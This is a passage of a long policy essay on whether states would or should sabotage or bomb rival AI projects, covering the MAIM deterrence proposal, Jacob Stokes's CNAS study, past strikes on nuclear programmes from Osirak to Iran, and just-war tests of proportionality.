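A government that refuses to sign a treaty may still want to stop its rivals from building a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the United States and China already have the motive and the means to wreck each other's most ambitious AI projects. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

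### How MAIM would work

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to building a superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of it, it may kill people in China too. If they keep control, they may gain an advantage that China can never make up. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought, for example, that advanced AI might find an enemy's missile submarines or perfect a defence against its missiles, so that the enemy's nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. China would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese one.

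The attacker would start with the least dangerous methods. Spies would find out what the rival was building. Hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage a training run, and open cyberattacks might follow. If nothing else worked, the attacker could bomb the data centers. A government that expected to lose its project this way would have little reason to make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected governments to continue using AI to strengthen their economies and armies, and did not ask them to stop developing it. They wanted governments to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. The threat of sabotage applies only when one state tries to dominate the others.

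They also claimed that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, because sabotage is relatively easy. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that sets out the argument, calls MAIM a "potentially stable deterrence regime" that could require care to maintain.

It is hard to test whether this deterrence already exists. If no state has attacked a rival's AI project, the threat may be working, but perhaps no project has looked dangerous enough, or no government would ever carry out the attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance." That sounds like the kind of bid MAIM should discourage, yet there is no public evidence that China has responded by sabotaging American training runs. China might have done so secretly,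 but a threat can't deter states that don't know about it.

### A similar threat with a different justification

Like Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and his co-authors described a world in which governments might bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country to prevent a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky began with a ban that would bind every country, including those enforcing it. MAIM has no ban or members, and the United States is as much a potential target as China. Each state acts for its own security and decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Nobody can object that an attacker is enforcing a treaty against a country that never signed it, but only because there are no agreed rules.

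MAIM also depends less on a belief in extinction than Yudkowsky's plan, which needs leaders who think a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A leader who thinks a superintelligence would obey its owner has even more reason to fear one owned by a foreign state. Deterrence might therefore restrain a government that considers superintelligence easy to control and would break a treaty to get it.

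Yudkowsky's essay met ridicule and accusations of violence, while MAIM drew detailed criticism from policy analysts. Researchers at RAND (a research organisation that advises the US government), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and at MIRI all responded to the idea in 2025. That December, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a commentary (CNAS, 2025) that described the policies under debate as ranging from "military preemption" to a government crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

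Schmidt and Wang had run large technology companies, and their standing probably helped the paper's reception. *Superintelligence Strategy* also used the familiar language of deterrence. It presented sabotage mainly as something self-interested states would do anyway, and people can discuss a prediction more calmly than a demand. It did not ask diplomats to declare that stopping AI matters more than preventing nuclear war.

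None of this makes the strike safer. MAIM is in one way more dangerous than Yudkowsky's proposal, because he hoped that the United States and China would act together against a holdout, whereas under MAIM they threaten each other.

### What deterrence would need

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and the victim can retaliate afterwards with the weapons that survive. MAIM requires a government to act against a project that is still under way and may look like ordinary business. In April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI, who later helped write the institute's draft treaty, asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published an article that month titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

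A state can stay behind a red line only if it knows where the line is. One obvious candidate is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in faster and faster cycles. But Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. If no one attacks developers during those stages, they may expect no attack later either. A limit in FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would be clearer but would have to be lowered repeatedly. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended that states clearly communicate their escalation ladders. A rival would then know how a state might respond, but would still need to know which project would provoke the response.

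The attacker also has to detect that a rival has crossed the line. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show what the chips are training. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore wanted states to make their data centers more transparent. They also wanted states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

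These measures would make MAIM more stable, but they require a government to make its most valuable computers easier for a rival to find and destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences and so left each open to the other's retaliation. But they needed a treaty to do it, and the appeal of MAIM is that it is supposed to work without one.

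RAND has also published a contrasting strategy, Frelinger and Mueller's (2026) "AGI Rideout," in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and prepares to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not present it as a way to win the race. If the United States could live with a Chinese AGI, it would have less reason to attack one. But resilient data centers are also harder to sabotage, so the policy would weaken the threat that MAIM relies on.

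Even when a government sees a rival cross the line, it may decide not to attack. Suppose its leaders think there is a probability *b* that the rival's project will give it decisive power. An attack has a probability *k* of preventing this and a probability *w* of starting a nuclear war. If *L* is the loss they expect from the rival's dominance and *W* is the loss from the war, attacking makes sense to them only if

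*bkL* > *wW*.

For illustration, suppose *k* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.1. Leaders who put *b* at 0.8 would attack unless they thought nuclear war was at least four times as bad as the rival's dominance. Leaders who put *b* at 0.05 would attack only if they thought the rival's dominance was more than four times as bad as nuclear war. Whether a government's threat to attack is credible can therefore depend on what its leaders believe about AI.

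A state considering a bid for dominance loses its project only if the rival detects it in time, decides to attack and succeeds. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the rival stops about half of all bids; at 50 percent, it stops one in eight. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Officials willing to accept that risk might also risk losing a data center.

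Cyberattacks are the part of the ladder that governments would find easiest to use, but their success is especially doubtful. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, citing differing views from Hendrycks and his co-authors, Abecassis, and a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Engineers could restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, so a single attack might delay them by only weeks. The attacker would then have to try again against people expecting it, or use something more violent.

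The fighting is also hard to limit after a bombing. Iran has already struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), but it did so during a war with the United States and Israel. A strike on China or the United States would hit a nuclear power on its own territory. The victim could not be sure the attacker would stop at data centers, and could bomb the attacker's data centers in return. A published escalation ladder might reassure the victim somewhat, if the victim believed the attacker would follow it.

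### Did Jacob Stokes recommend bombing China?

In late August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study of how AGI might affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes is a former Obama administration official who works on Asian security at CNAS. Many people learned of the study from headlines about airstrikes, but airstrikes are not among its nine recommendations.

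The closest recommendation is that the United States should hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes also wanted the government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China got it first. His other, much less aggressive recommendations include diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI, better ways to track progress towards it, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

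Stokes did discuss bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling attacks with missiles and bombs the "final option" and the "most dangerous." He placed them after physical infiltration and cyberattacks, and thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. MAIM's escalation ladder is much the same. He did not call for bombing China, but he went beyond a neutral survey of the possibilities by recommending that officials work out in advance when the United States might intervene.

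The coverage blurred this distinction to different degrees. Futurism's headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), is fairly close, because Stokes did want the government to think about intervention. TechRadar's headline presented an option as an instruction. "Proposes" is also too strong in *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an OECD incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. TechRadar also said that Stokes considered AGI inevitable, but in his summary he declined to judge whether or when it would arrive, and only supposed that it had arrived or was about to.

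In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the idea a dangerous delusion and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It noted that Kurt Campbell, one of the think tank's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. A supporter of MAIM might welcome some of this alarm, since a threat works only if the other side takes it seriously. But the commentary did not suggest that China should hold back its AI development, and it promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed." One newspaper commentary can't show what Chinese leaders would do, but this one suggests that a threat may provoke defiance.

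An exercise could make American officials less or more willing to attack a rival's AI project. They might learn that they couldn't find the right targets or control the war that followed, and drop the idea. Or planning an attack in detail might lead them to see it as a normal option. Chinese intelligence services would probably hear about the exercise but might not know which lesson the Americans had drawn.

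Stokes's own analysis contains two reasons to doubt that a strike would be wise. He argued that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impossible. If so, the United States would have time for responses short of war. He also wrote that AGI might emerge gradually or without anyone being able to observe it, in which case officials wouldn't know when to carry out their plan.

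Stokes reasoned from national interest, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did, and still got headlines much like the ones about Yudkowsky. Strategic language evidently gives an author only limited protection from such coverage. Stokes had named the country whose data centers the United States might bomb, whereas the phrase "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" names no country.

### Would leaders believe in the danger?

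Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI carries three risks: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt that states would do so over AGI.

One reason states might not attack is that superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Another is that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity." They cite Wildeford and Delaney on this point, along with a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. A president would have to explain to the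 public why attacking a data center, run by a company whose products millions of people use, was worth risking nuclear war.

RAND exercises support the idea that beliefs about AGI matter a great deal to how a government would respond to it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to build it an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the usual government procedures that might have caught a mistake. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, however, and participants in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences.

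Rendall and colleagues don't rule out preventive war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. The comparison is imperfect, because American spy planes had photographed the missiles and everyone knew what missiles could do. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion, which would be the closest equivalent to those photographs. They also worry about Taiwan because of its chip factories. Competition over AI could make a crisis there more likely to end in war, even if the crisis began for other reasons.

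They also doubt that China is currently racing to build a superintelligence, though they think it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. American threats to sabotage Chinese projects could help persuade it to start, because they would suggest that the United States considers superintelligence important.

Governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but their disbelief also undermines MAIM, because rivals have no reason to fear an attack on their AI projects. If leaders change their minds only when a rival's AI is visibly improving itself, they may have no time left for spying, negotiation or a second cyberattack. A military strike, the most dangerous option, could then be the only one that still seems fast enough.

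## What have past preventive strikes achieved?

Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent for bombing a country outside a treaty. He argued that without the attack, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The case fits his proposal less closely than he suggested, because Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel, the attacker, never has. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made one more likely.

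Attacks on nuclear programmes are still the closest thing we have to evidence about two quantities in the earlier expected-value test: *s*, the share of the risk that a strike removes, and *q*, the probability that the strike starts a nuclear war.

### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor. Iraq had wanted a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France would not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first turned to sabotage, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse that damaged the reactor cores before delivery, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iranian jets bombed the reactor site in Iraq in September 1980,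 days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage.

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had ever operated. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. Twelve days after the raid, the United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

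American officials later viewed the raid much more favourably. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to fifteen years.

### Did it stop an Iraqi bomb?

Reiter thinks the best defence of the raid comes from the analyst Jeremy Tamsett. Tamsett argued that the loss of the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that its engineers struggled so much with enrichment that they had no bomb by 1991.

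Reiter answers that the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium. Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Iraq would therefore have needed between just under eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, and it would have had to escape notice throughout, with French technicians continuously at the site. It would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used up fuel unusually fast, and France could have stopped supplying it.

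After the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

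Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and reached a similar but more mixed verdict. She thinks the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq meant the reactor to teach its scientists skills they would need if they later acquired a more suitable one. Reiter, by contrast, writes that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, citing the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people who knew the programme have accused of exaggerating.

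Neither account supports Barak's figure of fifteen years. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped him, so Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait when he did was a major reason Iraq failed to build a bomb.

Reiter's case also has a weakness. It relies on inspectors to catch cheating at Osirak, but the same agency missed a programme of 7,000 scientists a few years later. However, the agency was not visiting that programme's secret sites, and a reactor with many French technicians present would have been much harder to misuse unnoticed.

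In the earlier test, *s* can be negative. If the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely, it increased the danger it was meant to reduce. No estimate of how bad that danger was could then justify the raid, because a larger danger would make the mistake worse.

### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for patterns across all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A state had seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorised one that never took place, or if it asked another country to help. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they counted 16 actual attacks from 1942 to 2007. Only two took place in peacetime, and Israel carried out both.

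States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country they had already fought, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This rules out a computational error, but the finding still rests on a small number of cases.

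In the paper's 2009 version, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. In his account of individual cases, however, Fuhrmann writes that the United States left Chinese and North Korean sites alone partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly for fear of condemnation. Such fears may not show up in a pattern drawn from all cases if they were decisive in only a few very dangerous ones.

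A cross-national study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. If AI followed the same pattern, a government with a dangerous project would have good reason to hide it and finish it quickly.

### The attacks that leaders called off

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave more aggressively. In January 1963 his national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the president's two main concerns. According to a National Security Archive (2001) summary of research by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the programme or sending covert paramilitary teams against it, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Fuhrmann adds that the options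 included tactical nuclear weapons. According to the history magazine Origins, American officials approached the Soviet ambassador to find out whether the Soviet Union would ignore such action.

Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy meant it. Some think he wanted to explore joint military action with the Soviets, while Lawrence Freedman thinks he had no specific plan and was not really pressing for a strike.

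A State Department study argued against alarm over a Chinese bomb, concluding that it need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia and that existing policy could stay the same. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the study, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), though the title may overstate the study's influence. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States did not attack. During a border crisis in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites but did not do so.

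China has never used a nuclear weapon in war, so the people who advised patience seem to have been right. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that governments had decades to find out whether they were right about China, and would not have that time with a superintelligence. Still, Kennedy was well informed and deeply alarmed, and he seems to have overestimated the danger. A government's alarm about a rival's AI project would likewise not be good evidence that the project was dangerous.

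Other leaders came closer to attacking. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the Clinton administration was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, but reached an agreement instead. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warned that the North Koreans "will be coming south" if the United States tried a strike like Israel's on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

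These cancelled attacks matter for estimating *q* because leaders tend to abandon the strikes they expect to escalate, which makes the ones they carry out unusually safe. So although Israel's two peacetime raids did not start a war, they are weak evidence that such strikes rarely escalate. Almost all the countries targeted also lacked nuclear weapons. One exception was Israel in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at its Dimona reactor during the Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. No state has ever bombed Russia, China or the United States to stop a nuclear programme, so we can't infer from the precedents how any of them would respond to a preventive strike on a data center.

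### Syria in 2007 and Iraq in 2003

In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the American air force could do it easily, but he refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning or justification would cause "severe blowback." Israel destroyed the reactor that September, and few governments complained. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and never rebuilt.

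The strike on Syria is probably the best case for preventive strikes. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Syria, like Iraq in 1981, had put its main facilities in one place and depended on foreign suppliers. The Belfer Center brief suggests that a country at an early stage of its program may find it too costly to start again, whereas one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a bomb.

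Israel also waited until 2018 to officially acknowledge the raid, which made it easier for Syria's president to avoid retaliating. Yudkowsky's plan gives up this advantage, because he wants the allies to announce in advance what they will bomb and why. A public threat may prevent more violations, but it makes a strike more humiliating for a government that ignored the threat.

The Bush administration defended preventive force in its National Security Strategy of September 2002 and invaded Iraq six months later. Its main justification was that Saddam was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving his nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed more than a hundred thousand people. Braut-Hegghammer called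 the regime change disastrous and thought the air strikes on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 had been largely ineffectual.

During the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear plants because US intelligence did not know they existed. That failure may have contributed to the opposite error in 2003, when the United States went to war over a programme that did not exist. Analysts who have missed one secret programme have reason to suspect another, and Iraq's past deception made its denials hard to believe. A country that hid its data centers from attack could create the same problem.

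The earlier test assumed that the attackers had found a real AI project. If the probability of that is *c*, the expected benefit of a strike falls from *psV* to *cpsV*. The expected harm stays the same, because a country bombed by mistake can retaliate just as well. With the earlier numbers, and counting only people alive today, a strike that halved the risk was worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the project would end humanity, was above about 6 percent. If only half of the suspected sites are real AI projects, *p* has to be above about 12 percent.

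### Iran since 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that anyone would bomb Iran's nuclear sites, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild. In December 2024, after Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly, Messmer's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* cited Osirak as a warning about miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran six months later, and the United States joined the attack, bombing three nuclear sites.

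President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. Within nine months, the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again in a much larger war. It began days after indirect talks about a nuclear deal and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. US forces had hit more than 7,000 targets by the third week. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants between the two campaigns. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had seen no major rebuilding either, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*.

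The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, examined each stage of production in *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, which the table draws on.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Many of about 18,000 operating machines probably destroyed | Nearly 4,000 machines that were not running; possibly undeclared ones |
| Uranium conversion | The only plant destroyed | The option of building a new plant in secret |
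| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Much of it buried at Isfahan | Most of 440.9 kg, enough for nine or ten bombs after more enrichment |
| Scientists | An estimated 11 to 20 killed | Others whom Iran has probably trained |

It is much harder to say how long all this has delayed an Iranian bomb. After the 2025 strikes, a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, but the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Grossi thinks the strikes have set the programme back considerably, but he is "very skeptical" of estimates in days or months. He expects the enriched uranium and much of Iran's industrial ability to survive the war.

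In June 2026, the IAEA acknowledged in a confidential report that it had no information on Iran's enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the sites bombed a year earlier or the material stored there (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026). In July, IAEA chief Grossi told a Russian news agency that the uranium was probably still in place, based on satellite images and inspections from before the fighting, but that inspectors had to go back to be certain (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran's enriched uranium likely still at nuclear sites*, 2026). In August, experts still thought Iran might have enough uranium for up to ten bombs (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains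 a threat*, 2026).

The bombing wrecked the factories but left much of the most dangerous material, and the IAEA can no longer check where it is. American intelligence agencies say they would notice if Iran tried to dig it up. If they are right, the delay could last a long time, but only if the United States keeps watching and stays ready to bomb again.

### Data centers in the Gulf

During the 2026 war, Iran also struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. TechRadar reports that Iran used missiles and knocked some American military capabilities offline. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training AI.

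TechRadar goes too far in taking the attacks as a sign that bombing can be "fairly effective in neutralizing AI systems." An army that loses a cloud service for a while can still build and run AI, because the provider can move the work to another site. The attacks do show that a middling military power can hit a commercial data center, which is much easier to reach than an enrichment plant under a mountain. They also show that a country under attack can retaliate by hitting targets in other countries.

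### What this means for a strike on an AI project

Past strikes on nuclear sites have at best delayed the programs they targeted, and a delay removes risk only if people use the time to make the technology safer. Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. If the solution were equally likely to arrive in any of those years, a strike that delayed a dangerous AI project by two years would give people about a 7 percent chance of finding it before the project resumed, so *s* would be about 0.07. The strike would then be worthwhile only if *p* were above about 46 percent, counting only people alive today and keeping the other inputs from the earlier test unchanged.

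The allies could strike again each time the project recovered, but they would need fifteen strikes to gain thirty years. At the earlier estimate of a 5 percent risk of nuclear war per strike, fifteen strikes would make a nuclear war more likely than not. That estimate would be far too high for a country like Syria. The first strike might also frighten other governments into obeying the ban, though Iraq's reaction to Osirak is a reason not to count on that.

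A reactor also can't be moved before an attack. Even in the Second World War, the Allies had trouble with a target that Germany could repair or move. They repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme, but Fuhrmann writes that a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. This worked because the saboteurs knew the route and the Germans couldn't replace the cargo.

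AI chips are much easier to move. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 5,000 chips would weigh about 80 tonnes and fit on a few lorries. The new site would need a large power supply and cooling, which take longer to arrange and are hard to hide. In *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, Dolzikova (2025) suggests spreading out nuclear sites to protect them from attack, but warns that this may put hazardous material near more people. Data centers don't contain radioactive material, but splitting a training run between distant sites makes it harder to coordinate.

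If a strike destroys the chips before they are moved, their owner may not be able to replace them. France refused to rebuild the Osirak reactor after it was bombed, and an embargo on AI chips could similarly stop a country that can't make its own from rebuilding. A strike would achieve less against China, which has its own chip industry and so resembles Iran more than Syria in its ability to rebuild.

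Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Israel killed some of Iran's nuclear scientists, but ECFR considers it impossible to destroy the country's nuclear knowledge by bombing. AI researchers can continue their work in another building or country and take their software with them. A finished model is also far easier to save than Iran's uranium, which lies under rubble that the US monitors by satellite. The model's owners could send copies abroad before an attack.

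The allies would therefore have to strike before training was complete, and preferably well before. Past strikes on nuclear programmes also worked best when the attackers acted long before a bomb was near. But at that stage a government knows least about its target and can most easily mistake a dangerous project for a harmless one, or the reverse.

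## When would a strike on a data center be proportionate?

A strike that destroys its target can still be wrong. The usual standard for judging a strike is just-war theory, a tradition of moral rules about when states may go to war and how they may fight. Several of its conditions depend on the facts and the likely results. The attacker must have a just cause, meaning an aim serious enough to justify killing. Force must be necessary and a last resort, used only when peaceful measures have failed or clearly would fail. The attack must also have a reasonable chance of success and be proportionate. A separate condition concerns who may order it.

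### What counts as a threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer rejected preventive war but thought a state could strike before an attack was imminent if it faced a "sufficient threat." In his view, a threat is sufficient when an enemy clearly intends to injure, its preparations make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to attack first, but he thinks Israel was right to strike first because Egypt had deliberately put it in danger and it could not keep its reservists mobilised for long.

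In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that imminence matters mainly as evidence that harm is likely. An attack in progress usually makes harm very likely, but an attack further in the future can sometimes be more certain. He imagines a patient who will be paralysed in about a week and whose enemy has a detailed plan to kill him then. The police think the patient is deluded, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks it is permissible for the patient to kill his enemy first. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, though very rarely in practice.

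This reasoning supports Yudkowsky's argument, because a superintelligence could leave humanity as helpless as the patient. But the patient's enemy is planning a murder, whereas a government that builds a dangerous AI probably wants wealth or power and expects to survive.

### The North Korean data center

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagined North Korea using stolen chips to build an unmonitored data center, despite a ban that the great powers obey. Suppose the site has a 50 percent chance of ending humanity and the intelligence about it is good.

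The strike may lack a just cause, because North Korea's leaders would not intend to kill everyone, themselves included. The best argument that it has one is that the leaders are being reckless. Police can break into the home of a man who is growing a deadly virus in his kitchen, even if he means his neighbours no harm. McMahan complains that most defences of preventive war leave out what the target has done to lose its protection against attack. In this case, the leaders stole chips, hid the site and ignored a warning from the two strongest states that the project might kill everyone. That could make the leaders liable to attack, but not the people who live nearby.

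Walzer does not count an ordinary arms race as a threat unless someone breaks a "formally or tacitly agreed-upon limit," and North Korea never accepted the ban. But his own example suggests that a state can break such a limit without having agreed to it. The wider world had recognised the Straits of Tiran as an international waterway, and Israel had often said it would treat their closure as a cause for war. If nearly every state observed an AI ban, building a secret data center might similarly count as more than ordinary competition.

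A strike must also be necessary. *Americans Must Reject Preventive War Against North Korea*, an opinion article in The American Conservative about the country's nuclear weapons, argues that a preventive war can never be a last resort and is therefore always unjust. Taken literally, this would also forbid McMahan's patient from defending himself. Walzer asks only that states prefer other measures whenever these might work nearly as well. For a data center, these measures could include security guarantees, tighter sanctions, or sabotage of the site's power supply. If a small cluster needed years to finish a dangerous training run, there would be time to try all of them.

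Instead of using force to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons, other states can usually let it have them and threaten to retaliate if it uses them. Record's *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* argues that this works even against rogue states, because they have assets they don't want to lose. But a threat of retaliation can't prevent an accident that the builders of an AI don't expect. If the danger is real, force may therefore be easier to justify against a data center than against a North Korean missile.

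It is unclear whether a strike would succeed. North Korea could not easily replace stolen chips, but its army has long experience building underground, and the attackers would have to know the chips were still in the building.

The strike itself might kill few people. Retaliation is the larger danger, and much of it would fall on South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery. Suppose the strike cuts the risk of extinction from 50 to 25 percent but has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills five million people. Counting only people alive today, it would save about two billion lives on average and kill 500,000 people. Even if these invented numbers are badly wrong, the strike would still be proportionate.

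Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, treat the use of force as a transfer of risk, in which a state makes itself safer by endangering outsiders. On this view, it matters who bears the risk of a strike. South Koreans would be among the outsiders. Unlike most civilians in other people's wars, they would also share the benefit, because the AI would have killed them too. That makes the transfer fairer, but a South Korean government that thought the danger from AI was imaginary would see the risk from the strike and no benefit.

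### From one strike to a general rule

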